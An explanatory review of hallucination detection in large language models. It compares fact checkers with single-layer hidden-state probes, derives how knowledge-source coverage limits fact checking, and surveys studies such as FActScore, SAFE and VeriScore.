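# Limits of fact checking and single-layer probes for detecting hallucinations in large language models

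## What are the two kinds of hallucination detector, and what is each said to miss?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The text is nearly always fluent, whether or not it is true. Researchers call fluent output a hallucination when it is false, lacks support in the text the model was given, or rests on an invalid step of reasoning. A hallucination detector scores each output for how likely it is to contain such a failure. Two common designs are fact checkers and probes. A fact checker compares the claims in the output with an outside source such as Wikipedia, a database or web search. A probe instead uses the numbers that the model computes while it writes.

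### Three kinds of failure

A model may answer "Jeddah" when asked for the capital of Saudi Arabia, an example of a false fact given in the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025). The capital is Riyadh, and anyone can show the error with an atlas.

A statement can also count as a hallucination when a given text does not support it, whether or not it is true. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that receives a passage placing the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa. The model's summary puts the source in "mountain ranges" instead. In another example, from Alansari and Luqman, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be right, but it counts as a hallucination in a task that requires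 answers from a given document, because the reference text does not contain it.

Reasoning errors are different because they don't require a false or unsupported fact. For example, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11, an equation Huang and colleagues also use, might correctly subtract 3 from both sides to get 2x = 8, then divide by 2 incorrectly and report x = 3. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates such invalid inferences from unsupported premises because correcting a premise means going back to the source, while correcting an inference means redoing the calculation. The survey also shows how an inference error spreads. In one case, a model took the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 to be 29 (it is 1), used wrong remainders in later products, and reached a wrong final answer that agreed with its wrong working.

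Researchers disagree about these boundaries. Huang and colleagues classify the equation as unfaithfulness because the response contradicts itself. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to count only confident errors as hallucinations, so a model that answers "I don't know" has not hallucinated. They audited 91 papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. When they re-tested published detectors, the detectors flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident wrong ones. Two detectors reported to succeed at "hallucination detection" may therefore detect different things.

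### One sentence inside a model

To see what a probe reads, suppose a model is given the text "The capital of Saudi Arabia is". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Say there are six here, one per word. It then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *LLM Hallucination Detection* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested two models, and in one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

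The six vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer does two jobs. Its attention heads bring in information from the current token and the ones before it, and its feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector that was already there. In the standard design, which Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, set out in full, the rule for one token is

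h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update,

where h(ℓ) is the token's hidden state after layer ℓ, and h(0) is the vector it started with. The name for the running vector that collects these updates is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers read from it and write to it.

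At the start, the vector for the last token represents little more than the word "is" and its position. For the model to continue correctly, attention has to bring in relevant information from "capital" and "Saudi Arabia", and the layers have to add something that favours "Riyadh". After the last layer, the model converts this one vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, which could be "Riyadh" or "Jeddah", appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

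Six tokens and 32 layers give 192 hidden states, or 786,432 numbers. A detector that reads one layer at one token reads only 4,096 of them. It misses less information than that fraction suggests, because each layer adds its update to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that information written there stays unless a later layer removes it, so a late hidden state can still contain what early layers wrote. However, different sequences of updates can add up to the same hidden state, and a detector that reads only that state cannot tell which sequence produced it.

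### Checking the text, reading the activations

A fact checker works on the finished text. Typically it splits an output into atomic claims, short statements of one fact each, then looks for evidence on every claim and judges whether the evidence supports it. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it can check any model's output, and it can show the user the evidence behind a verdict. However, it depends on finding that evidence. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that retrieval-based checkers have high precision when the evidence exists, but that outside calls add delay and the checkers perform worse when the source's coverage is low. Strictly, coverage is the share of claims for which the source holds evidence that settles whether they are true.

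A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states without changing the model itself. They record the hidden states for outputs already labelled correct or hallucinated, then fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. A single-layer probe, also called a static probe, reads the hidden state of one layer, either at one token or averaged over tokens. Once trained, it takes little compute to run and does not need to look anything up. It does require access to the hidden states, which companies that sell a model only as an online service do not usually give.

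Other detectors use the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, or sample several answers to one question and measure how much the answers disagree. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that sampling misses errors when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

### What a detector's score means

Most studies of detectors report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the detector gives a random hallucinated output a higher score than a random correct one. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.0.

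Suppose a detector scores six answers. The three hallucinated ones get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three correct ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each hallucinated answer with each correct one gives 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. The hallucinated answers at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all three correct answers, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than all but the correct answer at 0.6. The hallucinated answer therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

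AUROC compares pairs of answers, so it doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are. But their frequency matters to a user who raises an alarm whenever a score passes some threshold, because it affects what share of the alarms are false. For example, a detector might catch 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flag 10% of correct answers at the chosen threshold. (If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.93, which most papers would present as a strong result.) If half of 10,000 answers are hallucinated, this detector raises 4,000 true alarms and 500 false ones. If 1% are hallucinated, it raises 80 true alarms and 990 false ones, so only about one alarm in thirteen is real, even though the AUROC is the same.

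The results in *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) show the same effect. Its detectors look for the exact tokens at which a hallucination begins, which make up only 2.4% of tokens in the main dataset. A simple baseline classifier reached an AUROC of 0.900 on that dataset but a PR-AUC of 0.330. PR-AUC summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all thresholds, and a random detector would score 0.024, the share of true cases. The baseline was therefore far better than chance but still raised many false alarms. The paper's own detector had a slightly lower AUROC (0.895) but a higher PR-AUC (0.362), so which of the two looks better depends on the measure.

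PR-AUC can mislead in the other direction, making a poor detector look good when hallucinations are common. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tests detectors on models that answer questions about medical images. One of these models hallucinated in 76.5% of its answers, so random guessing would have scored a PR-AUC of about 0.765. A detector called RadFlag scored 0.73 on that model, and its AUROC was 0.37, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Both metrics need to be read alongside the hallucination rate.

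### The double charge

The sharpest criticism of both designs comes from a September 2025 paper by Li and colleagues at Huazhong University of Science and Technology. Their abstract divides existing detectors into two main categories: fact checking, which they say is "fundamentally constrained by external knowledge coverage", and static analysis of hidden states, which they say "fails to capture deviations in reasoning dynamics". As a remedy, they propose HSAD, a detector that uses how hidden states change from layer to layer.

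Li and colleagues assert both criticisms but test neither directly. They compare HSAD with ten other detectors, none of which is a fact checker, so the results don't test the claim about coverage. Three of the ten read internal states, and HSAD outperforms them. But the comparison uses four question-answering datasets and counts an answer as hallucinated when it is not similar enough to a reference answer. This scoring doesn't assess the steps that led to an answer, so a correct answer reached by a bad inference would pass. In the Chinese version of the paper, they also report capping answers at 64 tokens, which leaves little room for written reasoning.

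The word "reasoning" is also ambiguous. Li and colleagues use it for the passage of a vector through the layers, which they treat as a thought process unfolding in time. Most readers would take a reasoning error to be a wrong step between two written lines, like the faulty division above. A single-layer probe, by construction, cannot detect change between layers, but it doesn't follow that it misses wrong steps in an argument. The wording of the criticism makes the two claims easy to confuse.

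Other researchers share the first complaint more than the second. Alansari and Luqman call retrieval-based detection extremely sensitive to the quality of external knowledge. This worry is broader than coverage, since a source can also be wrong or out of date. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) pairs the two complaints much as Li and colleagues do, but its second complaint concerns which token a probe reads rather than reasoning. It objects to reading a single position because the false tokens may come at the beginning of the output.

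The charge therefore combines claims that need different kinds of evidence. It is close to a matter of logic that a fact checker cannot settle a claim its source doesn't cover. Yu and colleagues note that in an open-ended search, failure to find a source does not show that a claim is false, and they would have the checker return "unknown". Only measurement can show how often this happens, and how much less often when the checker can search the whole web. The charge leaves out a second possible failure, which may matter more. A checker limited to looking up facts might miss the error in the solution to 2x + 3 = 11 even with perfect coverage, because nothing in that solution is a fact one could look up in an encyclopedia.

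The first question about probes is what a single hidden state reveals about false answers, and the next is whether it also reveals invalid steps. If it does reveal invalid steps, the second charge fails as most people would read it, whatever happens between the layers. If a detector that tracks hidden states across layers does better, that could be because the changes between layers carry extra information, or merely because the detector has more numbers to work with or a stronger classifier. Only a controlled comparison can separate these explanations. Tracking hidden states from one written step to the next is a different remedy, aimed at reasoning in the ordinary sense. Any of these detectors may do well on the kind of question it was trained on but not on other kinds. Combining a fact checker with a probe will help only to the extent that the two miss different errors.

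## Why does the coverage of a knowledge source limit a fact checker?

A fact checker can refute a false claim only when its source contains evidence against it. If the source contains nothing relevant, the checker must either accept the claim, which can let false claims through, or flag it without evidence, which can reject true ones. The number of errors depends on coverage in a way that is simple to derive. The evidence in this section concerns false factual claims, not invalid reasoning or departures from a given text.

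### One biography, step by step

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She discovered uranium and kept a tabby cat." A fact checker first splits this text into four atomic claims: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, she discovered uranium, and she kept a tabby cat.

The checker then searches its source, using the claim or the name of the claim's subject as the query, and keeps the few passages that match best. A judge, now usually another language model, compares each claim with those passages and gives a verdict. An encyclopedia's article on Curie gives Warsaw and 1867, so the source supports both claims about her birth. According to the article on uranium, Martin Klaproth discovered it in 1789, 78 years before Curie was born, which contradicts the third claim. If no passage mentions a cat, the verdict on the claim about a cat is "not enough evidence".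 *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) used these three verdicts to label 185,445 claims for training and testing fact checkers.

The last step combines the verdicts into a score, which depends on whether the unsettled claim about the cat is counted. The source supports two of the four claims, so the biography scores 50%. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, also report a measure that leaves out unsettled claims and divides the number of supported claims by the total number of supported and contradicted claims. On that measure, the same biography scores two out of three, or 67%.

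### FActScore

Saeed and Razniewski credit this pipeline to FActScore, a method from 2023. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, define the score of a response y as

f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y).

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y), the share of atomic facts in a response that the knowledge source supports, over the prompts the model answers. The researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Human annotators corrected a machine-made split into atomic facts, and freelance fact-checkers labelled each fact using English Wikipedia as the source. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71.5%. Two people labelled a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 96%, 90% and 88% of the facts respectively. This agreement shows that people check facts against Wikipedia in much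 the same way, but the facts they marked as unsupported could still be true.

Min and colleagues also built automatic versions, the best of which came within two percentage points of the human scores. But a hallucination detector needs the individual verdicts, and many of these can be wrong even when the score for a whole model is accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel. One automatic version came within 0.4 points of the human score for ChatGPT, yet its F1 score for identifying individual unsupported facts was only 70.5 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unsupported facts found.

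*FActScore* has a single label, "Not-supported", for facts that Wikipedia contradicts and facts it doesn't mention. Min and colleagues chose this deliberately because they define accuracy relative to a source that users trust, not as truth in general. To test the effect of this choice, they searched the whole web for 30 unsupported facts that ChatGPT had written about rarely mentioned people, and found that three were true. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, which Wikipedia didn't mention but Google Books listed. Wikipedia was also a favourable source for this test, since every person in the test had a page there.

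*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, still uses the same formula and its three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts count equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself.

### Two rules for missing evidence

The designer of a fact checker has to decide whether to flag claims, like the one about the cat, that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The checker can flag only the claims that the source contradicts (the contradiction rule) or every claim that the source fails to support (the support rule).

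Both rules are in current use. *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI answers about the news, follows the contradiction rule. Its raters mark a claim false only when evidence clearly contradicts it, and mark everything else true, even ambiguous claims. *EAVer* (2026), an agent that checks long answers, follows the support rule, since its label "unsupported" includes claims that the evidence merely fails to confirm. The argument for the support rule is that the burden of proof is on the claim, so it isn't accepted until evidence establishes it. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) compares this to a significance test, where a researcher keeps the default hypothesis until the data justify rejecting it. Even so, that project keeps a separate verdict, "uncertain", for claims that the relevant evidence doesn't resolve.

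A fact checker can flag only the claims its source contradicts, or every claim its source doesn't support, and this choice can greatly change the number of flags. Saeed and Razniewski audited articles that GPT-5-mini had written from memory on subjects with a Wikipedia page. The source contradicted 1.2% of the claims and neither supported nor contradicted another 30.5%. The first rule would flag about one claim in 80, and the second nearly one in three.

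### Deriving the limit

Let k be the coverage of the source, r the chance that retrieval finds the decisive evidence when the source contains it, and v the chance that the judge gives the right verdict once it has that evidence. Assume for now that the source covers true and false claims equally well, and that a judge without decisive evidence always answers "not enough evidence".

Under the contradiction rule, the checker catches a false claim only if the source holds the evidence, retrieval finds it, and the judge interprets it correctly. The share of false claims caught is therefore

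k × r × v.

None of these factors can exceed 1, so their product cannot exceed k. Better search raises r and a better judge raises v, but neither can raise the share caught above the source's coverage.

The support rule has no such ceiling. It misses a false claim only if the judge has the decisive evidence and wrongly answers "supported", which happens to at most k × r × (1 − v) of false claims. But it also flags true claims. A true claim passes only if the source covers it, retrieval finds the evidence and the judge gets it right, so the share of true claims flagged is 1 − k × r × v. Even with perfect retrieval and a perfect judge, that share is 1 − k.

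In an example with invented numbers, a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. Coverage (k) is 0.7, r is 0.9 and v is 0.95, so k × r × v is 0.5985. If the judge gives the opposite verdict whenever it errs, it does so for 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 3.15% of claims.

- Under the contradiction rule, the checker catches about 60 of the 100 false claims. It also flags 3.15% of the 900 true ones, about 28.
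- Under the support rule, it misses only 3.15% of the false claims and catches about 97. But it flags 40.15% of the true claims, about 361.

The table adds the results for perfect retrieval and verdicts (r = v = 1). Precision is the share of alarms that are right.

| Rule | Retrieval and verdicts | False claims caught, of 100 | True claims flagged, of 900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | r = 0.9, v = 0.95 | 60 | 28 | 68% |
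| Support | r = 0.9, v = 0.95 | 97 | 361 | 21% |
| Contradiction | perfect | 70 | 0 | 100% |
| Support | perfect | 100 | 270 | 27% |

If everything else is perfect, the checker contradicts 70 false claims, supports 630 true ones and leaves 300 unsettled. Of the unsettled claims, 30 are false and 270 are true, and nothing in the source distinguishes them. A designer could flag all of them, none, or a random half, but each extra false claim caught adds nine false alarms on average. Coverage therefore limits the trade-off between misses and false alarms under any rule, but it caps the share of false claims caught only if the checker uses the contradiction rule. Li and colleagues call fact checking "fundamentally constrained" by coverage, which is true of the trade-off, but a fact checker doesn't have to miss every false claim outside its source.

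Yu and colleagues recommend returning "unknown", which is more honest than either rule but leaves the same 300 claims unresolved. In this example, 10% of them are false, the same rate as among all 1,000 claims, so an "unknown" result doesn't change the probability that a claim is false.

AUROC, the usual measure of detectors, can be high even when the source leaves many claims unsettled. Suppose the perfect checker gives contradicted claims a high score, unsettled ones a middle score and supported ones a low score. A random false claim then scores higher than a random true one unless both are unsettled, which happens in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of pairs. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 1 − 0.045 = 0.955. Most readers would consider that excellent, even though the checker has no information on 30% of the claims.

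A detector's precision also depends on how often the model is wrong. If half of the 1,000 claims were false, the perfect checker would catch all 500 and flag 150 true ones, so its precision would be 77% instead of 27%. In the small check by Min and colleagues, 27 of the 30 unsupported facts about obscure people had no support anywhere on the web, so flagging all 30 would have been reasonable.

### When retrieval or the judge fails

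A checker can return "not enough evidence" even when its source covers the claim. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, asked a model who plays Cindy Lou Who in the Grinch film. The model correctly named Taylor Momsen, who played her in the 2000 film. One checker searched Wikipedia using only the question, found no relevant passage and flagged the answer as a hallucination. When the search found the relevant passage, the checker accepted the answer, so the error came from retrieval and not from a gap in Wikipedia's coverage.

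Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated these causes on 293 claims from three datasets. They first gave the checker small stores built from the evidence that human annotators had used, which made retrieval easy. The judge received the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had such evidence. The checker still answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that had a definite correct verdict, and the judge had received complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the judge did not give a definite verdict. In the other 18, automatic validation rules overturned the judge's definite verdict.

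One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The checker retrieved a sentence that describes the holiday as honouring those contributions, and the judge's written reasoning was that the claim was false. But the judge then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because that verdict had no supporting passage, a validation rule changed it to "not enough information". Someone who looked only at the final verdict would wrongly conclude that the source lacked the relevant information.

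The researchers then ran the same claims against full collections, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages. The judge received complete evidence less often for the Wikipedia claims, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points across the datasets. A larger source can thus raise k while lowering r.

The derivation also assumed that a judge reports when it lacks decisive evidence, but real judges often don't. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested language models on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web. The models gave a verdict of insufficient evidence on only 69% of the claims for which it was correct. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, four current judges picked a side 21% to 48% of the time, although they were instructed not to. The derivation counts such claims as uncovered because the evidence in the source doesn't settle them.

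A checker's measured catch rate can exceed the coverage of its source, because the judge can sometimes guess correctly from what it learned in training. Some designs rely on this. *EAVer*, for example, lets its agent approve claims without searching when it is confident about them. But the judge may have learned the same falsehoods as the model it is checking. In the 2023 tests by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT judging from memory alone rated InstructGPT's biographies 82.1% accurate, while human annotators using Wikipedia rated them 42.5% accurate. With retrieved passages, ChatGPT's estimate was 47.6%. The gap is probably smaller today because newer models know much more, but their knowledge is still incomplete.

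### Why sources rarely deny what never happened

So far we have assumed that true and false claims have the same coverage. Real sources cover false claims less well, because people mostly write down what is true. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, explain that this is unavoidable for knowledge bases, which are structured collections of facts such as Wikidata, because the true negative statements about any subject are practically endless. An editor can list what Curie discovered, but not everything she didn't discover, win or own.

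A source can usually refute a false claim only by containing a truth that is incompatible with it. False details about real things are often easy to refute this way. For example, "Curie was born in Paris" conflicts with any article that gives Warsaw, because a person has only one birthplace. But the source may contain nothing to compare with a claim about a cat, or about something wholly invented, such as a book or minor award that never existed.

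Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) argue in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* that a knowledge source may contain nothing that directly contradicts a false rumour. Their main example is a rumour that producing COVID-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks. If that were true, credible outlets would probably report it. Because it is false, nobody had a reason to write that vaccine production would spare sharks. Human fact-checkers refuted the rumour by tracing it to the assumption that COVID-19 vaccines use squalene, a substance harvested from sharks, and showing that the assumption was wrong. A checker that searches only for text contradicting the claim itself would not find this refutation, because the claim does not mention squalene.

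To see how common such cases are, the researchers studied 100 false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes, two fact-checking organisations, and kept the 75 that a text-based checker could in principle handle. Professionals had refuted only 20 of the 75 (27%) with evidence that directly contradicted the claim. For 49, they had to connect the evidence to the claim's origin, for example by showing that a story came from a satirical site or misread a tax law. They rejected five because no trusted evidence supported them, and one because of expert statements. If the source directly contradicts only 27% of false claims, even a perfect checker using the contradiction rule would catch 27 out of 100, rather than the 70 in the table.

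That figure probably understates coverage of language models' errors. Professional fact-checkers choose rumours that are hard to dismiss, whereas a model often gets a date or a name wrong. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts from PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported. Thirteen were each contradicted by a single Wikipedia sentence. Another seven looked false only because Wikipedia's relevant pages didn't mention them, such as a film missing from an actress's page. The other ten were subjective, irrelevant or the result of mistakes in Wikipedia or the labelling. So Wikipedia contradicted 13 of the 20 apparent factual errors, or 65%. The sample is tiny and covers only people with Wikipedia pages, but it suggests that missing counter-evidence is a substantial problem in checking hallucinations too.

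Common benchmarks can hide the effect of limited coverage. Thorne and colleagues produced their claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, so the original sentence often refutes the false claim. Datasets of real rumours have a similar problem, because once a fact-checker publishes an article, the web contains a refutation that didn't exist when the rumour started. Glockner and colleagues found such leaked evidence for at least 69.7% of 16,244 false claims in one large dataset. A classifier trained on that dataset gave the right verdict for 59% of PolitiFact claims with leaked evidence and 26% of those without. Existing refutations help with a rumour that keeps circulating, but not with a falsehood that a model has just invented.

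Missing evidence suggests that a claim is false when the source would almost certainly contain the claim if it were true. Suppose a source covers 90% of true claims but only 27% of false ones, and retrieval and verdicts are perfect. Of the 1,000 claims in the example, 90 true and 73 false ones stay unsettled. The unsettled claims are false 45% of the time, compared with 10% for all claims, and the support rule has a precision of 53%. If the source is a complete list, any claim missing from it is false. As Razniewski and colleagues point out, anyone who knows that a list of Curie's doctoral students is complete can infer that she did not supervise Louis de Broglie. A company's database of its own staff allows the same inference, but an encyclopedia mostly doesn't, and few sources state which of their lists are complete.

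This also means that a low rate of contradictions is weak evidence of accuracy. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a website for browsing the audited articles, reports that the share of claims with support falls from 94% to 56% as subjects get further from the starting article, while the share that the evidence contradicts stays below 2%. The accompanying paper concludes that the model does not assert more falsehoods about remote subjects, but the data don't establish this. If the model did invent more details about obscure people, most of those details would also be unverifiable, because nobody would have written anything that contradicts them.

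### What sources leave out

The most obvious gap is in rare subjects. Wikipedia's volunteers have limited time and write about what interests them, and Saeed and Razniewski note that it leans towards Western subjects and under-represents women and the Global South. A checker using the support rule would therefore raise more false alarms about some groups of people than others, even if the model were equally accurate about all of them. Finding out how large these gaps are, and how much of them web search can fill, requires measurement.

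Any source that someone has to update will lack recent events. The automatic version of FActScore used a copy of Wikipedia from 1 April 2023, which contains nothing about later events. Li and colleagues list slow updates and limited coverage as weaknesses of the method. An outdated source can leave a claim unsettled or, worse, contradict a claim that has since become true. In a manual check of 100 supposedly false claims, Glockner and colleagues found five that later became accurate.

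Many facts are private or recorded only where a checker can't reach them, such as in e-mails, behind paywalls or in books that nobody has digitised. Sometimes nobody has collected the information at all. Glockner and colleagues discuss a claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco are illiterate. No comparable statistics existed, so the fact-checkers had to trace the figure to a ten-year-old request document from USAID, the American aid agency.

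New research results take time to reach reference works. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* took its correct answers from curated scientific databases and warns that those answers can have the same gaps and delays as the databases. A checker that relies on such a database may flag a correct report of a new finding, and a test whose answers come from the same database would count that false alarm as correct. Other claims are missing because they have to be inferred from several facts, and a source may contain all of those facts without stating the conclusion.

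## How large is the coverage gap, and how far does wider search close it?

Even with web search, human annotators leave roughly 30% to 40% of the factual claims in model answers undecided. This figure overstates the coverage gap, because a claim also stays undecided when the search misses the evidence or the claim is too vague. Wider search reduces the gap but introduces errors. Except where noted, the evidence in this section concerns false factual claims.

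### How many claims stay undecided

Wikipedia alone doesn't cover enough of what people ask chatbots about. For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) extracted 7,917 names of people, products, places and other things from real chatbot conversations, and 52% had no Wikipedia page. Wikipedia covered science and history best, and newer or niche subjects less well. The 52% figure measures coverage only loosely because it counts subjects rather than claims. An article about a company may mention a founder who has no page, and an article about a famous person still omits most facts about them.

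To check answers about these subjects, the researchers used the top ten Google results for each name instead of Wikipedia. They dropped names with no usable pages left, so the results leave out the most obscure subjects. They then asked 15 models for a paragraph on each remaining subject. Depending on the model, the pages supported 75% to 93% of the claims. For GPT-3.5, the figure was 92% on places but 80% on people.

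Support was also lower for subjects without a Wikipedia page, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate more about them. But their checker follows the support rule, so it also flags true claims it can't confirm. Subjects without a Wikipedia page probably have less written about them elsewhere too, so lower support could mean more false claims, lower coverage or both.

The gap is clearer in studies where people label each claim. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), annotators checked 320 claims from model answers against up to ten Google results each. They found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Some inconclusive claims were too vague to check. One was that a systematic review of sex differences in the effects of nicotine had appeared in a certain journal in 2019, with no detail identifying the review. For others, the search results left part of the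 claim, or the connection between its parts, unconfirmed. The evidence was limited to titles, links and short snippets, so the full pages would probably have settled some of these claims.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had professional annotators examine the pages themselves. Their 1,913 claims came from answers by eleven models to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three annotators judged each claim, and if even one found evidence that settled it, the researchers generally kept that verdict. Even so, 29.2% of the claims stayed undecided, and another 9.1% were opinions or other statements that can't be true or false. Only two claims had no candidate page, so almost all the undecided claims had pages that didn't settle them.

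If we leave out the 9.1%, the pages settled 1,179 of 1,738 claims, or 68%. This is close to the 70% coverage assumed in the previous section's example, although the measured figure also reflects failures of search. The audit of GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia articles in that section left a similar share undecided, 30.5% compared with 32% here.

The share of contradicted claims varies much more, from 1.2% in that audit to 13.1% in the Japanese data. Niwa and colleagues used questions about rumours that had already circulated, so ministries and newspapers had a reason to publish corrections.

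An archive of published fact checks contains many such corrections but few confirmations of true claims. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), professional fact-checkers rated only 8.0% of 118,112 claims true, so a checker that applied the support rule using their archive would flag nearly every ordinary true claim.

The measured gap also depends on the judge. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), two automatic judges compared 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool with the Reddit posts retrieved for them. This tests whether the posts support the claims, not whether the claims are true. One judge labeled 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were labeled unsupported by both. Both judges' rates were highest in finance, which was also one of the harder fields in *WildHallucinations*. Comparisons between fields may therefore be more reliable than the rates themselves.

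### Searching more than once

A checker that sends one query per claim can miss evidence that a better query would find. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SAFE, which therefore searches repeatedly for each claim. A language model splits an answer into claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and drops those irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it writes a Google query and uses the results to write the next one. After a fixed number of searches, it classifies the claim by whether the results support it. For the claim that Marie Curie discovered uranium, a first search might return pages about polonium and radium, which she did discover. The model could then search for who discovered uranium and find Martin Klaproth.

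Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with crowdworkers on about 16,000 facts, and the two agreed on 72%. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. If that sample is typical, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all the facts, plus any that both got wrong. SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowdworkers. But Song and colleagues point out that the test used only biographies, where most sentences state simple facts.

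They also found SAFE's preparation of claims slow and expensive. Processing 100 claims one after another took 35 minutes with GPT-4, and the fixed instructions for the rewriting and relevance steps alone cost about $1.70. Their own method, VeriScore, extracts claims that already make sense on their own and uses each as a single search query. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure of factuality, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. Human checking costs far more. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $85 for an average answer with 11.3 claims.

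Repeated search is most useful when the evidence is spread over several pages. Suppose someone asks a model who composed the score for the 1977 space film featuring Luke Skywalker, and it answers "Joy Williams". A search for the whole question may find no page that connects all these details. *KnowHalu* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) splits the question into steps. It first confirms that the film is *Star Wars*, then uses that result to ask about the composer.

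The system can search with a specific query or a general one. The specific query, "Did Joy Williams compose the score for 'Star Wars'?", includes the name from the answer, which may lead the search to pages about the wrong person. The general query asks who composed the score, so it can find John Williams. The system then judges the answer twice, once against the retrieved text and once against a version of that text rewritten as short subject-relation-object statements, and combines the two judgments.

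With a small language model and Wikipedia as its source, KnowHalu reached 72.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers supplied the relevant evidence directly, accuracy rose to 80.7%. Having to find the evidence therefore lowered accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, but even with the evidence supplied, the system misjudged 19.3% of answers.

A simpler baseline scored 46.7% with Wikipedia and 61.0% with the supplied evidence. KnowHalu led it by about 26 points when both methods had to search and by about 20 when both were given the evidence. Most of this lead seems to come from judging the answer more carefully rather than from finding better evidence.

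### What web search adds for newer models

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested the effect of web search with HaluCheck, a benchmark in English and Chinese. For its main text task, language models altered names, numbers and other details in Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions. A detector has to decide whether a text contains an error and, if so, find and correct it. It can also answer "uncertain", which earns half a point.

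Without search, the five Qwen3 models in the search experiment scored between 53% and 63% on the Chinese texts, where always answering "uncertain" would have scored 50%. Adding search results improved detection, location and correction, and the models answered "uncertain" less often. Search generally helped more than letting the models reason before answering. Weaker models gained more than stronger ones, but even with search they could still perform worse than the best models without it.

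Qiu and colleagues attribute the remaining errors partly to evidence that was incomplete, noisy or poorly matched to the text, and partly to the models' difficulty in using it. Coverage is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the researchers created the benchmark's errors by altering published facts, and the correct version is usually somewhere on the web. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model finds and uses evidence under favourable conditions. Search would probably help less with invented details about obscure subjects.

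### How often missing knowledge causes an error

Pavlíček and colleagues, whose experiments with small and large collections appear in the previous section, also traced where their checker lost the evidence. When it searched the large collections, it gave wrong answers on 90 claims for which human annotators had recorded evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues sorted them by the first point at which that evidence went missing:

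| What happened to the evidence | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It was not in the collection | 37 | 41% |
| The collection held it, but the search did not find it | 28 | 31% |
| The search found it, but the checker dropped it before judging | 3 | 3% |
| It reached the judge, but the verdict was wrong | 20 | 22% |
| Technical failure | 2 | 2% |

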